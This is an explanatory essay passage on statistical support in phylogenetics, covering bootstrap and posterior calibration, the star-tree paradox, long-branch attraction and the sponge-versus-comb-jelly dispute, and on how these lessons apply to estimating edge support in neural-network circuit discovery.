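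Huelsenbeck and Rannala reported in 2004 that, in simulations, a clade's posterior matched its probability of being correct when the model was right. They also found that posteriors were much too high when the model was simpler than the process that generated the data, and slightly too low when the model was more complex than necessary. Morrison (2010), in *Bayesian posterior probabilities*, replotted their results and disputed the first finding. He argued that posteriors between about 0.3 and 0.9 were slightly too high even under the right model, by up to 0.05 with 1,000 sites.

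Morrison's evidence for this is weak. His test used 20 averaged points from each graph, and he conceded that the original data would have been better. If the simulations did draw their trees and branch lengths from the prior, the gap cannot come from Bayes' theorem and must be due to chance or imperfect sampling. The error is far larger under a model that is too simple, where the posterior was at worst nearly twice the true probability.

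A mismatched prior can also make posteriors poorly calibrated. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* (Kolaczkowski and Thornton, 2009) summarises simulations in which posteriors matched the share of correct inferences when the prior matched the simulated conditions, but could differ from that share when the prior was vague.

Researchers can test calibration by simulating data from their fitted model, but a poor model can pass because the test doesn't check whether the real data came from a different process. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* applies such a test to a tree of horseflies. The estimates were well calibrated, even though trees simulated from the fitted model differed slightly in shape from the inferred ones, a sign that the prior for trees was wrong.

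### The charge of overcredibility

One team built a tree of mammals from 22 genes. Of its 27 internal branches, 11 reached 95% support by posterior but not by bootstrap, and none did the reverse. The team suggested the bootstrap might be too conservative. In *Overcredibility of molecular phylogenies obtained by Bayesian phylogenetics*, Suzuki, Glazko and Nei (2002) suspected instead that the posteriors were too high.

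They simulated DNA for four species so that no tree deserved strong support. In most of their tests, they generated a third of the 15,000 sites on each of the three possible trees. In others, all four lineages split at once. The table shows how many of 50 datasets gave some tree at least 95% support.

| How the data arose | Model used in the analysis | Posterior | Maximum likelihood bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
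| Three trees in equal parts | Correct for each part | 21 | 0 |
| Three trees in equal parts | Too simple about types of change | 36 | 0 |
| Three trees in equal parts | Ignores that sites change at different rates | 41 | 2 |
| All lineages split at once | Too simple about types of change | 31 | 2 |

The first row doesn't show how the measures perform under a correct model, because the analysis wrongly assumed that all the sites shared one tree. Suzuki and colleagues also describe a simulation by other researchers, based on a tree of 23 snakes, in which the analysis used exactly the right model. In that simulation, both measures tended to understate how often clades were real, bootstrap support more so. Suzuki and colleagues replied that their own simulations were more realistic, because biologists never have the right model and often combine genes with different histories.

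Higher posteriors are not always a mistake. O'Reilly, Puttick and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic methods surpass parsimony when assessing clade support in phylogenetic analyses*, simulated thousands of datasets of physical characters and deliberately analysed them with an overly simple model. Bayesian support was higher than bootstrap support for both true and false clades. With at least 350 characters, nearly all the false clades fell below 80% support, so a biologist using that cut-off would have reported almost only true clades.

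The bootstrap is not always cautious either. Morrison notes that bootstrap support tends to be too low for clades that are probably real and too high for clades that probably are not. In the simulations he examined, support went from too high to too low at a true probability of 0.3 under the right model and 0.8 under one that was too simple.

### The star-tree paradox

Suppose three species split from one ancestor at the same moment, and a biologist considers only the three trees in which two of the species form a clade. The data favour none of these trees on average, so most biologists would want each tree's posterior to approach one third as the sequences get longer. Lewis, Holder and Holsinger (2005) and Yang and Rannala (2005) reported that one of the three trees sometimes gets a posterior close to 1. Biologists call this the star-tree paradox because a tree whose branches all meet at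 one point is shaped like a star.

Kolaczkowski and Thornton answered in 2006 that the problem should disappear with enough data. To imitate infinitely long sequences, they gave every combination of letters exactly its expected frequency, and the three trees' posteriors came out equal. Steel and Matsen showed why this does not settle the matter in *The Bayesian 'star paradox' persists for long finite sequences*. Each of the three trees is supported by a different combination of letters. These combinations are equally common on average, but in a sample of n sites, the chance differences between their counts grow with √n. The differences shrink towards zero as a share of all sites, but the likelihood depends on the counts.

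Steel and Matsen proved that the chance of a posterior above 99%, or any other level below 100%, does not fall to zero as the sequences get longer. They assumed equal priors for the three trees and a smooth prior for branch lengths, and *Priors for the Bayesian star paradox* (2009) extends the result to less regular priors. Despite the paradox, Bayesian inference can still recover a clade that exists. *Consistency of Bayesian inference of resolved phylogenetic trees* (Steel, 2010) finds that the method is statistically consistent when the data come from a fully resolved tree, so with enough data it will settle on the true tree.

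### Two wrong models of a fair coin

The star-tree paradox can occur even when the model of evolution is correct. A biologist who looked at the estimated branch lengths would see that the internal branch was close to zero and the three trees hardly differed. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) reports a worse problem that occurs when all the competing models are wrong.

They illustrate it with a fair coin and two models. One gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6, so they are equally wrong. With equal priors, the log-odds in favour of the second model are

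ln(0.6/0.4) × (heads − tails) = 0.405 × (heads − tails)

In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of 100. The log-odds are therefore typically about 40 in either direction, which means odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 for one of the models. The posterior lies between 1% and 99% only if the coin lands heads between 4,995 and 5,005 times, which happens in 8.8% of datasets. With a million tosses, the posterior lies in that range in 0.9% of datasets. A lead of 12 tosses is enough for a posterior above 99% however many tosses there are, and chance produces larger leads as the number of tosses grows.

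The problem persists for a long time even when one model is slightly better. If the models assign probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth, and its posterior will eventually approach 1. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. That share of datasets stays above 1% until after 11,000 tosses.

Yang and Zhu found the same behaviour in trees. They simulated four species that split at the same time, with sites that changed at different rates, and analysed the data as if all sites changed at the same rate. The share of datasets that gave one tree a posterior above 99% rose from 8% with the shortest sequences to 97% with the longest. They then simulated a real clade with a very short branch and again assumed a single rate in the analysis.

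| Sites | A wrong tree gets over 95% | A wrong tree gets over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 26.6% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Yang and Zhu write that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". They acknowledge that one could defend the posterior as a correct summary of the evidence under the stated assumptions, and blame users for leaving out the true model. They reply that biologists have worked on better models for three decades, and that extreme sensitivity to the model is undesirable in any case.

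### Two remedies

Lewis and colleagues proposed giving unresolved trees some prior probability. For the coin, this means adding a third model in which the probability of heads is exactly 0.5, which would quickly gain more support than the other two. Yang and Zhu object that an exact three-way split may be biologically implausible, and that the results become very sensitive to the prior. Yang and Rannala instead proposed a prior that favours shorter internal branches as the dataset grows, but this is not really a prior because it depends on the amount of data.

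Neither proposal corrects for a wrong model of evolution. In Yang and Zhu's simulation of four species, the best-fitting internal branch length was above zero, although the true length was zero. Each resolved tree therefore fitted the data better than the star tree, and with long enough sequences the star tree would have had a lower posterior probability than the resolved trees even if the prior had included it.

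A common check for the star-tree paradox is to test whether a tree's internal branch is distinguishable from zero length. *Fine-Scale Phylogenetic Discordance across the House Mouse Genome* applies this check to the high posteriors for trees of 14,081 stretches of mouse DNA. The internal branch was statistically indistinguishable from zero in only 247 of them. The paradox is therefore unlikely to explain most of the high posteriors, but a wrong model of evolution can also make an internal branch look longer than zero.

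The other remedy combines the posterior with the bootstrap. Two teams of biologists suggested it in 2002 and 2003, and Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, worked out the theory. They draw B bootstrap datasets, calculate the posterior for each and take the average:

bagged posterior = (1/B) Σ P(T | D*)

where D* is a bootstrap dataset. They found 100 such datasets sufficient in their applications. The researcher also chooses how many observations M each one contains. Huggins and Miller suggest N^0.95 by default for N original observations, or N^0.75 if the models are probably quite wrong and data are plentiful.

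Suppose 10,000 tosses of the coin give 5,050 tails and 4,950 heads. The different measures then give the tails-biased model the following support.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | Over 99.999% (odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1) |
| Bootstrap support | 84% |
| Bagged posterior, M = 10,000 | 84% |
| Bagged posterior, M = 6,310 (N^0.95) | 79% |
| Bagged posterior, M = 1,000 (N^0.75) | 62% |

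The bootstrap and the bagged posterior with M = N agree because almost every bootstrap dataset gives one model a posterior near 100%, so averaging the posteriors is much like counting how many datasets favor each model. If two models are equally wrong, this average is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 in large samples. If M instead grows more slowly than N (but faster than √N), the average approaches one half, which is the answer most people would want.

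Huggins and Miller also tried bagging on the DNA and proteins of 13 whales and a hippopotamus. For each of five models of evolution, they collected the most probable trees until their probabilities totaled 99%. These sets overlapped substantially more between models when they came from the bagged posterior than from the ordinary one. Bagging takes roughly a hundred times as much computing, and it slightly overstates the uncertainty when the model is right.

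Another of their simulations is closer to circuit discovery because the task was to select parts. The outcome depended on the cube of variable 5, one of ten correlated variables, but the analysis wrongly assumed a linear relationship and allowed at most two variables. In the limit of infinite data, two pairs of variables fitted best and equally well, 2 and 3 or 7 and 8. With large datasets, the ordinary posterior became nearly certain of one pair or the other, depending on the sample. Bagging with M = N spread the probability about evenly over these four variables, and smaller values of M shifted some of it to variables 4, 5 and 6. Bagging thus removed the false certainty, but it could not make up for a model whose best fits excluded variable 5.

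### A likelihood for a deterministic network

A posterior over circuits would have the same form as one over trees. Each circuit's posterior would be proportional to its likelihood times its prior, and an edge's posterior would be the sum of the posteriors of all circuits that contain it. The first difficulty is that a circuit, unlike a tree, has no ready-made likelihood. A neural network always gives the same output probabilities for the same prompt, so the only randomness is in the choice of prompts.

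A researcher can still construct a likelihood, for example by drawing the next word at random from the full model's probabilities for each prompt and computing the probability the circuit assigns to it. On average, a circuit assigns these words a lower log-probability than the full model does, and the gap measures how badly the circuit reproduces the model's predictions. Any sparse circuit will have some gap, so all the sparse candidates are wrong models, which is the situation Yang and Zhu warn about.

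Suppose circuit A has an average gap of 0.100 per prompt and circuit B a gap of 0.101, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the log-odds in favour of A average 10, with a standard deviation of 10. B would have a posterior above 99% in about 7% of datasets. With a million prompts, A would be practically certain every time. A researcher would then have learned that A is better by 0.001 per prompt, which is no reason to think that the network uses A but not B. Researchers who can generate prompts can make the posterior as extreme as they like, whereas biologists have a limited amount of DNA to analyse.

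Another way is to assume that the full model's score on each prompt equals the circuit's score plus normally distributed noise. The researcher then has to choose the noise's standard deviation. Halving it multiplies the log-odds by four, so odds of 3 to 1 (75%) become 81 to 1 (99%). Yang and Zhu describe the same effect with measurements on a balance, where overstating the precision of the data pushes posteriors towards 0 and 1.

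### A prior over subgraphs

The full network always has the best expected fit, so the prior has to favour small circuits. Biologists can give equal priors to all fully resolved trees of the same species because those trees are equally complex. Equal priors for all subgraphs of GPT-2 small would mean including each of its 32,491 edges with probability one half, so almost all the prior probability would go to circuits with around 16,000 edges.

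Huggins and Miller's regression prior suggests an alternative. Each part is included independently with a small probability q, so a circuit with k of the E possible edges has a prior proportional to

qᵏ (1 − q)ᴱ⁻ᵏ

With q = 0.01, the expected size is about 325 edges. Adding an edge multiplies the prior by 1/99, so an edge is worth including only if it raises the total log-probability of the data by more than 4.6. That threshold is 0.0046 per prompt with 1,000 prompts and 0.0000046 with a million, so many more edges will meet it with the larger set. The size of the circuit inferred for the same network therefore depends on the number of prompts as well as on q.

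The prior's penalty on extra edges also counts against backup pathways. If a network has two pathways and each is sufficient on its own, a circuit with both fits little better than a circuit with one, so the posterior would favour a single pathway even if the network normally uses both.

### A sampler that reaches every good circuit

The number of subgraphs of GPT-2 small has 9,781 digits, so the researcher would need MCMC, and every step would require running a new circuit on the prompts. The chain also has to mix, meaning it moves freely between all the high-probability regions. Aris-Brosou and Xia (2008), in *Phylogenetic Analyses*, cite a theoretical result that very simple samplers can take extremely long to converge when sampling trees. Programs such as MrBayes use several kinds of move and run "heated" chains, which accept unfavourable changes more readily and so can cross between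 high-probability regions.

Interchangeable pathways would make mixing harder for circuits. Suppose the two pathways have ten edges each, and the sampler adds or removes one edge at a time. To switch pathways, it must either break the first or add nine edges of the second that do nothing until the tenth is added. With q = 0.01, nine useless edges make a circuit about 10¹⁸ times less probable, so the chain would in practice never cross. Each run would give nearly 100% support to the edges of whichever pathway it found first. Hudelot and colleagues' precaution of starting several runs at random would reveal the problem only if the runs found different pathways.

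Moves that exchange whole pathways would help if the researcher already knew the pathways. The coin problem would remain even if the sampler mixed perfectly. With many prompts, the posterior would favour whichever pathway happened to fit that sample slightly better.

### Edge probabilities in Bayesian networks

Statisticians already calculate probabilities for edges in another kind of graph, the Bayesian network. Each variable in the network has arrows pointing to it from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. Biologists have used these networks to infer which genes regulate each other.

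Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner (1999), in *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks*, followed Felsenstein's approach by resampling the data, learning a network from each replicate and recording how often each feature appeared. Friedman and Koller (2003), in *Being Bayesian About Network Structure*, calculated posteriors instead. Once the variables are in a fixed order, with parents before children, the sum over networks becomes manageable because it splits into separate sums over each variable's possible parents. Their sampler therefore moves between orders rather than networks. Ten variables have about 3.6 million orders but more than 4 × 10¹⁸ possible networks.

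The order of a neural network's components is largely known, since information flows from earlier layers to later ones. The rest of the method is harder to apply. In a Bayesian network, the researcher does not know which arrows exist, and each variable still varies at random once its parents are known. In a neural network, all the edges exist and each activation is an exact function of its inputs, so the method would at best recover the wiring diagram the researcher started with. Circuit researchers need to find out which edges matter for a behaviour, and an edge's posterior has no clear meaning until they define what makes an edge matter.

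One workable definition is that an edge matters if its average effect over all relevant prompts exceeds a threshold. In the earlier example, the edge had an estimated average effect of 0.13 with a standard error of 0.02, and the threshold was 0.10. If all values of the true effect are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the edge matters is 93.3%, the same as its bootstrap support.

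A more informative prior would reflect that most edges have effects near zero, so a high score is probably partly due to chance. If the prior for effects is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, the posterior falls to 74%. The researcher could estimate that standard deviation from the scores of all the other edges. This calculation needs no prior over subgraphs and no MCMC. But it treats edges one at a time, so it could still give a low probability to an important edge whose backup takes over during patching.

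### Selection frequencies are not posteriors

Some interpretability researchers use Bayesian terms to describe statistics simpler than posterior probabilities. Parekh calls the inclusion frequencies in CIRCUS "a frequentist analogue" of posterior inclusion probabilities, which are the regression counterpart of clade posteriors. He considers a full Bayesian treatment unnecessary for a small grid of pruning thresholds.

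A posterior inclusion probability and an edge's frequency in CIRCUS both range from 0 to 1, but they are weighted differently. The inclusion probability counts each model in proportion to its prior and to how well it explains the data, while CIRCUS counts every setting equally. If an edge survives under three of nine settings, its frequency is 33%, regardless of how good the nine circuits are. But if the three circuits that contain the edge had 90% of the posterior between them, its inclusion probability would be 90%.

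More data also affects the two kinds of number differently. It will usually move a posterior towards 0 or 1, sometimes too far, as in the coin example. A frequency over pruning settings changes only if the circuits change, and each of Parekh's circuits comes from a single prompt. Bootstrap frequencies depend on a sample of prompts, and they approximate a posterior in special cases such as the 93.3% above. To interpret a frequency over settings as a posterior, a researcher would first have to say what the probability is about and why each setting deserves the same weight.

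## High support for wrong answers

An inferred tree or circuit can be wrong because of sampling error or systematic error. Sampling error comes from limited data and shrinks as the data grow. Systematic error comes from a wrong model or a biased method, and more data does not remove it. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 50 grams too high, and its readings also vary at random by about 20 grams. The average of 100 weighings has a random error of only 2 grams, but it is still about 50 grams too high. Resampling the 100 readings would show the 2-gram random error but not the 50-gram bias.

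Bootstrap support does not reveal bias in the tree-building method, because biologists build every replicate tree with the same method. Bayesian posterior probabilities are conditional on the model of evolution, so they can be too high when that model is wrong. If a method is biased towards a clade that does not exist, a larger dataset will usually raise that clade's support.

### Long-branch attraction

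The best-known systematic error in phylogenetics is long-branch attraction, in which two fast-evolving lineages look like close relatives when they are not. Biologists draw a branch longer when more changes occur along it. A DNA site has only four possible letters, so two lineages that change often sometimes arrive at the same letter independently. Parsimony treats such a match as evidence of shared ancestry.

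*Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading* (Felsenstein, 1978) works out when this happens for four species and characters with two states. In the true tree, an internal branch separates species A and B from species C and D. A and C evolve quickly, so each character has a high probability P of changing on each of the branches leading to them, and a lower probability Q on each of the other three branches.

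A character helps parsimony to choose a tree only if two species share one state and the other two share the other. With P = 0.3 and Q = 0.05, Felsenstein's formulas give these frequencies:

| Species that match | Tree favoured | Share of characters |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, and C with D | The true tree | 4.1% |
| A with C, and B with D | A wrong tree | 7.9% |
| A with D, and B with C | The other wrong tree | 2.3% |

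A and C both change in 9% of characters (0.3 × 0.3), while the internal branch changes in only 5%. Chance matches between the two fast lineages are therefore more common than real evidence for the true tree. In general, parsimony settles on the wrong tree when

P² > Q(1 − Q)

With Q = 0.05, this happens once P exceeds about 0.22. The next table shows how many more characters favour the wrong tree than the true one as the dataset grows.

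| Characters | Average lead of the wrong tree | Standard deviation of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 383 | 34 |

With 100 characters, the wrong tree's lead is about as large as its random variation, so the true tree sometimes wins. With 1,000, the wrong grouping of A with C will usually have more than 99% bootstrap support. With 10,000, the true tree has practically no chance of winning. Collecting more data would therefore make a biologist more certain of the wrong answer.

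Because the conditions might seem extreme, Felsenstein left readers to decide whether this result was a warning about parsimony or a reassurance. The problem disappears if change is rare enough. For example, if P is six times Q, parsimony finds the true tree with enough data as long as Q is below about 2.7%. He still wanted biologists to consider their methods "guilty until proven innocent".

Maximum likelihood avoids the error if the model of evolution is right, but Felsenstein conceded that biologists would hardly ever have a model they could believe. Even with the right model, maximum likelihood is guaranteed to find the true tree only with unlimited data. Mar and colleagues simulated proteins for seven species and analysed them with the model that had generated them. Maximum likelihood found the true tree in only 9 of 50 datasets when two branches were 50 times as long as the others,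 and in only 1 when they were 70 times as long.

### Sponges or comb jellies

For more than a century, most biologists thought that sponges were the first lineage to split off from all other animals. In 2008, a study of genes from 77 organisms put comb jellies first instead. Comb jellies are marine predators with nerves and muscles, which sponges lack. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* recounts that dozens of later studies have supported one side or the other. The evidence is faint because the first two splits happened about 600 million years ago and may have been less than five million years apart.

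Studies that favour sponges have reported support close to the maximum. *Exploring genome gene content and morphological analysis to test recalcitrant nodes*, which compares the sets of genes that species have, gives a posterior probability of 0.99 to a clade of all animals except sponges. *Evidence for sponges as sister to all other animals* attributes earlier results to poorly fitting models and concludes that biologists can "wholly" reject the view that comb jellies branched off first.

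Steenwyk and King (2025) appeared to strengthen the case for sponges. They ran 785 tests on new data and ten older datasets, using genes that favoured the same answer under two kinds of analysis. All 490 statistically significant tests favoured sponges. Then Dunn, Zhou and colleagues, in *Response to Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root*, rescored the genes in the most inclusive version of the new dataset.

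| | Genes for sponges first | Genes for comb jellies first |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 82 | 6 |
| Corrected scores | 174 | 370 |

If a fair coin toss decided which answer each gene supported, a split as uneven as either row would have a probability below one in 10¹⁵. The same data therefore gave overwhelming statistical support to either answer, depending on how researchers scored the genes.

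Dunn and colleagues traced the published result to two errors. The first was in how the published analysis compared quartets, or sets of four species, with a simplified tree for each hypothesis. A quartet of two sponges and two other animals contains no information about which lineage came first, but it often matched the simplified tree for sponges and never the one for comb jellies. The dataset had 29 sponges and only 13 comb jellies, so the overall bias favoured sponges. The second error was calculating likelihoods on trees with unresolved branches, which gave single genes log-likelihood differences in the hundreds or thousands. Most of the corrected differences were below 10.

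Of the 869 genes, 56 could not help settle the question because they had no data for comb jellies, or none for the non-animals that biologists need to locate the root of the tree. The published analysis still counted 45 of them as evidence for sponges.

Steenwyk and King had analysed the data in many ways because they knew that small choices could change the answer. But applying a faulty scoring procedure to more datasets repeats its error. They asked Science to withdraw the paper, and the journal published *Retraction of Research Article “Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root”* on 5 February 2026.

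The retraction does not prove that comb jellies came first. *Improving Orthologous Signal and Model Fit in Datasets Addressing the Root* reports that filtering the genes changed the inferred root in two of five datasets, even with the same model. A 2023 study of how genes are arranged on chromosomes strongly favoured comb jellies, but a December 2025 article challenged its statistics. The dispute was still open in early 2026, and the lead researcher on the chromosome study thinks it might take decades to settle.

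### An edge that is wrong every time

The same thing can happen to an edge in a circuit. Suppose an edge has a true average effect of 0.08, and the researcher keeps edges with an effect above 0.10. The edge should stay out of the circuit. However, the researcher uses an approximation that gives it an average score of 0.12. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the edge will enter the circuit this often:

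| Prompts | Standard error | Kept with approximate scores | Kept with exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 66% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

With 100 prompts, the edge's support will probably be modest enough that the researcher doubts it, but with 10,000, almost every bootstrap replicate will contain it. Stability selection would also keep the edge, and a certified circuit would include it, because both depend on how consistently a procedure selects an edge.

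Gradient approximations are one likely source of such bias, though they may usually underestimate effects rather than overestimate them. Méloux and colleagues found that EAP's scores in GPT-2 small were generally lower than the exact effects. An edge with a true effect of 0.12 and an average score of 0.08 would almost never enter a circuit based on 10,000 prompts, so its support would be close to 0%. A researcher who keeps the top 300 edges will still get the right ones if the approximation shrinks every score by the same proportion, but may pick wrong ones if it shrinks some scores more than others.

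Researchers can check for this bias with a manageable amount of computation by calculating exact scores only for edges near the cut-off. If the gap between an edge's exact and approximate scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, the average gap over 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.01, so a bias of 0.04 would be obvious. Checking 100 edges would take about 40,000 runs, compared with 65 million to calculate exact scores for every edge in GPT-2 small on 2,000 prompts.

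The choice of ablation, meaning how researchers disable a component, can have an equally lasting effect. Méloux and colleagues cite 2024 work by several teams, including Miller and colleagues, as evidence that results can depend on this choice. In Yavuz's later experiment on capital cities, twelve neurons mattered under zeroing but not under swapping. They could have 100% support with zeroing and 0% with swapping, however many prompts the researcher used. Neither figure would be wrong in itself, but it would be an error to report either as support for "the" circuit without naming the ablation.

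The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what a researcher can find. "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" differ only in grammatical number. A component that detects that a verb should come next may have the same activation for both prompts, in which case patching it changes nothing and it always scores zero. That is fine if the researcher wants to know how the model handles number, but misleading if the researcher presents the circuit as everything the model needs to produce the verb.

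Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts with random noise at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the noise strength, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. They recommend testing a range of strengths, because a circuit that appears at only one strength may be an artefact of that choice.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods that were standard at the time. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

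*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability methods have a similar problem, because they can find plausible explanations in networks that have learned nothing. In one demonstration, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights, then looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual significance test. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

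Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it may not be due to chance. A random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and words like "awful" are evidence of a bad review. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that information about sentiment is present, but not that the network learned to compute sentiment.

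The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on control networks as well. Besides randomising all the weights, researchers can:

- randomise one block of the network, to see whether the result depends on what that block learned
- apply a random rotation to the activations
- shuffle the labels in the data
- use an earlier checkpoint from partway through training.

Comparing probe results with those from randomised networks eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper calls passing such a test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of the same trained network could all pass.

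Edge support alone can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Every network has 300 edges with the largest average effects on a given set of prompts, even if those effects are tiny. With enough prompts, a random network's top 300 edges will be the same in nearly every replicate, so they will have almost 100% support. The comparison should therefore include the size of the effects as well.

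It is also easy to find a larger effect in a trained network than in a fully random one, because the random network cannot do the task. A better control would keep the network's ability to do the task and remove only the mechanism in question, but researchers would have to know a lot about the mechanism to build such a control.

The genes without comb jellies were a natural control of this kind. They contained no evidence for either side, so any apparent support for one side had to come from the method. Circuit researchers could include prompts that give the model no task and check whether their method still returns a well-supported circuit.

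### Checks that resampling does not provide

Biologists have developed several checks for systematic error, and each has a counterpart for circuits.

| Check on a tree | Counterpart for a circuit |
|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis with a different model of evolution | Repeat discovery with a different scoring method or ablation |
| Test whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data | Test whether the circuit predicts the effects of new interventions |
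| Simulate DNA on a known tree | Build a network around a known circuit |
| Plot support against the share of clades that are real | Plot edge support against the share of edges that are in the known circuit |

Lartillot, Brinkmann and Philippe (2007), in *Suppression of long-branch attraction artefacts in the animal phylogeny*, used the first two to study nematodes, a group of fast-evolving worms. They first used a standard model that applies one pattern of change to every site in a protein. When they used fungi to locate the root, nematodes branched off before insects and vertebrates separated. When they added closer relatives of the animals under study, nematodes grouped with insects and other arthropods. The model gave both of these contradictory positions a posterior probability of 1.

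They then tried a model called CAT, in which each site can have its own preferred amino acids (the building blocks of proteins). Nematodes now grouped with arthropods whichever relatives they used. The researchers had split the data at random into two halves, and each model gave consistent results across both, so only the disagreement between models could reveal the error.

To find out which model to trust, they first trained each on half of the data and measured how well it predicted the other half. CAT did better. This didn't show whether CAT was good enough, so they simulated proteins from each fitted model and compared them with the real ones. The real proteins averaged 2.93 different amino acids per site. The standard model predicted 3.45, and CAT predicted 2.95.

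This difference explains the mistake. If a site accepts only two or three amino acids, two unrelated species will have the same one by chance a third to a half of the time. Under a model that allows all 20 amino acids at every site, the estimated probability may be as low as 1/20, so many chance matches count as evidence of shared ancestry. CAT also formally failed the test (p = 0.007), but its gap of 0.02 amino acids per site is probably too small to matter much.

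For circuits, the first check is most useful when the methods have different weaknesses. EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients, so they could both select an edge because of an error they share. Agreement between EAP-IG and exact patching would be stronger evidence. A disagreement would show the researcher where to look, but not which method was right. Biologists face the same difficulty. *Maximum Likelihood Inference of Small Trees in the Presence of Long Branches* lists several ways to detect long-branch attraction but notes that none can guarantee that it caused a particular tree.

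The second check needs interventions that the researcher did not use to find the circuit. Suppose that patching edge a alone has an effect of 0.3, and so does patching edge b alone. Their scores would be the same in either of these situations:

| How the edges are related | Patch a | Patch b | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive steps in one pathway | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Separate pathways whose effects add up | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

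If the circuit shows the edges as consecutive steps, patching both should give 0.3, and a result of 0.6 would prove the circuit wrong. Resampling the single-edge scores could never reveal the mistake, because those scores are correct.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied and targeted interventions for a similar reason. It recommends swapping activations between prompts over simply disabling components, because swapping better distinguishes rival explanations. But rival explanations can still score equally on swapping tests, as the two XOR algorithms did.

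### Calibrating support on known answers

The most direct check is to measure how often well-supported parts are real in test cases where the truth is known. Hillis and Bull did this for bootstrap support, but their result held only under favourable conditions. A calibration curve is useful only if the test cases are about as hard as the cases it will be applied to.

In *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data*, Howard-Snyder, Dumm and colleagues (2023) matched the difficulty of their simulated data to that of real data. They simulated genomes on trees based on more than two million real SARS-CoV-2 genomes. To measure how hard each dataset was, they counted the different clades found among its most parsimonious trees, since more clades mean more ambiguity. An earlier set of simulations was easier than real data by this measure, so they adjusted how much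 mutation rates varied between sites until the simulated datasets had about as many clades for their size as the real ones (a ratio of 0.97).

The researchers then compared the true trees with the most parsimonious ones. Most differences were small and local, and came from the same mutation arising independently on neighbouring branches. The researchers used this pattern to design a new support measure, which samples the most parsimonious trees and randomly adds deviations of this kind. On the simulated data, it was more accurate than the bootstrap and the existing Bayesian programs they tested.

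Interpretability researchers could calibrate edge support in a similar way. They would build many networks with known circuits, run the bootstrap on each, and group the edges by support. If 800 edges had at least 95% support and 600 of them belonged to the known circuits, researchers could estimate that an edge with that much support in a similar network has roughly a 75% chance of being correct.

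Repeating the exercise with more prompts would separate sampling error from systematic error, because sampling error should shrink as the number of prompts grows. If a quarter of the edges with high support were still wrong with a million prompts, the remaining error would have to be systematic.

Suitable networks already exist in InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues introduced in 2024 and trained to follow known circuits. MIB includes one of these networks. Both benchmarks mainly test whether a discovery method scores edges inside the known circuit higher than edges outside it, not whether the scores are calibrated. A method could rank every edge correctly and still give 99% support to edges just outside the circuit, as long as it gave 100% to those inside.

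Other results from networks with built-in mechanisms are encouraging but narrow. The two hand-built circuits that Shi and colleagues tested behaved as expected, and Makou and colleagues could distinguish two rules they had trained small networks to follow. Both studies tested whole circuits, and nobody seems to have published a calibration curve for the support of individual edges.

Existing networks with known circuits may also be too easy as tests. InterpBench's training method prevents components outside the known circuit from affecting the output, so its networks should have few edges with effects just below the cut-off, like the one with a true effect of 0.08 and a cut-off of 0.10. Ordinary networks probably have many edges with small effects, and some have backup pathways. A calibration curve from InterpBench alone could therefore make edge support look more reliable than it is in ordinary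 networks.

Howard-Snyder and colleagues' solution would work here too. Researchers could count the different edges among equally faithful circuits of the same size, in an artificial network with a known circuit and in an ordinary network. If the ordinary network had many more, they could make the artificial one harder by adding backup pathways and weak connections until the numbers were similar.

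## When one average hides several mechanisms

A clade can have 100% bootstrap support even though most genes contradict it. Genes in the same species can have different histories, and an analysis that pools them returns the history with the most support overall, even if the margin is small. Circuit discovery similarly averages edge scores over prompts, and the average does not show whether a model handles some prompts differently from others.

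### Why genes disagree about one history

Biologists distinguish the species tree, which records how populations split, from a gene tree, which records the ancestry of the copies of one gene. Suppose species A and B are each other's closest relatives and C branched off earlier. If we trace one copy of a gene from each species back in time, the copies from A and B first reach the population ancestral to A and B alone. They may meet there in a common ancestral copy, or they may still be separate when they reach the older population that was also ancestral to C. If they are still separate, any two of the three copies are equally likely to meet first, so the gene tree will group C with A or B two times out of three.

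The chance that the two copies fail to meet in the first population is e^(−t), where t is the length of that branch in coalescent units. One unit is as many generations as the population has copies of the gene. With 10,000 individuals and two copies each, a unit is 20,000 generations. The probability that the gene tree matches the species tree is therefore

(1 − e^(−t)) + (1/3)e^(−t) = 1 − (2/3)e^(−t)

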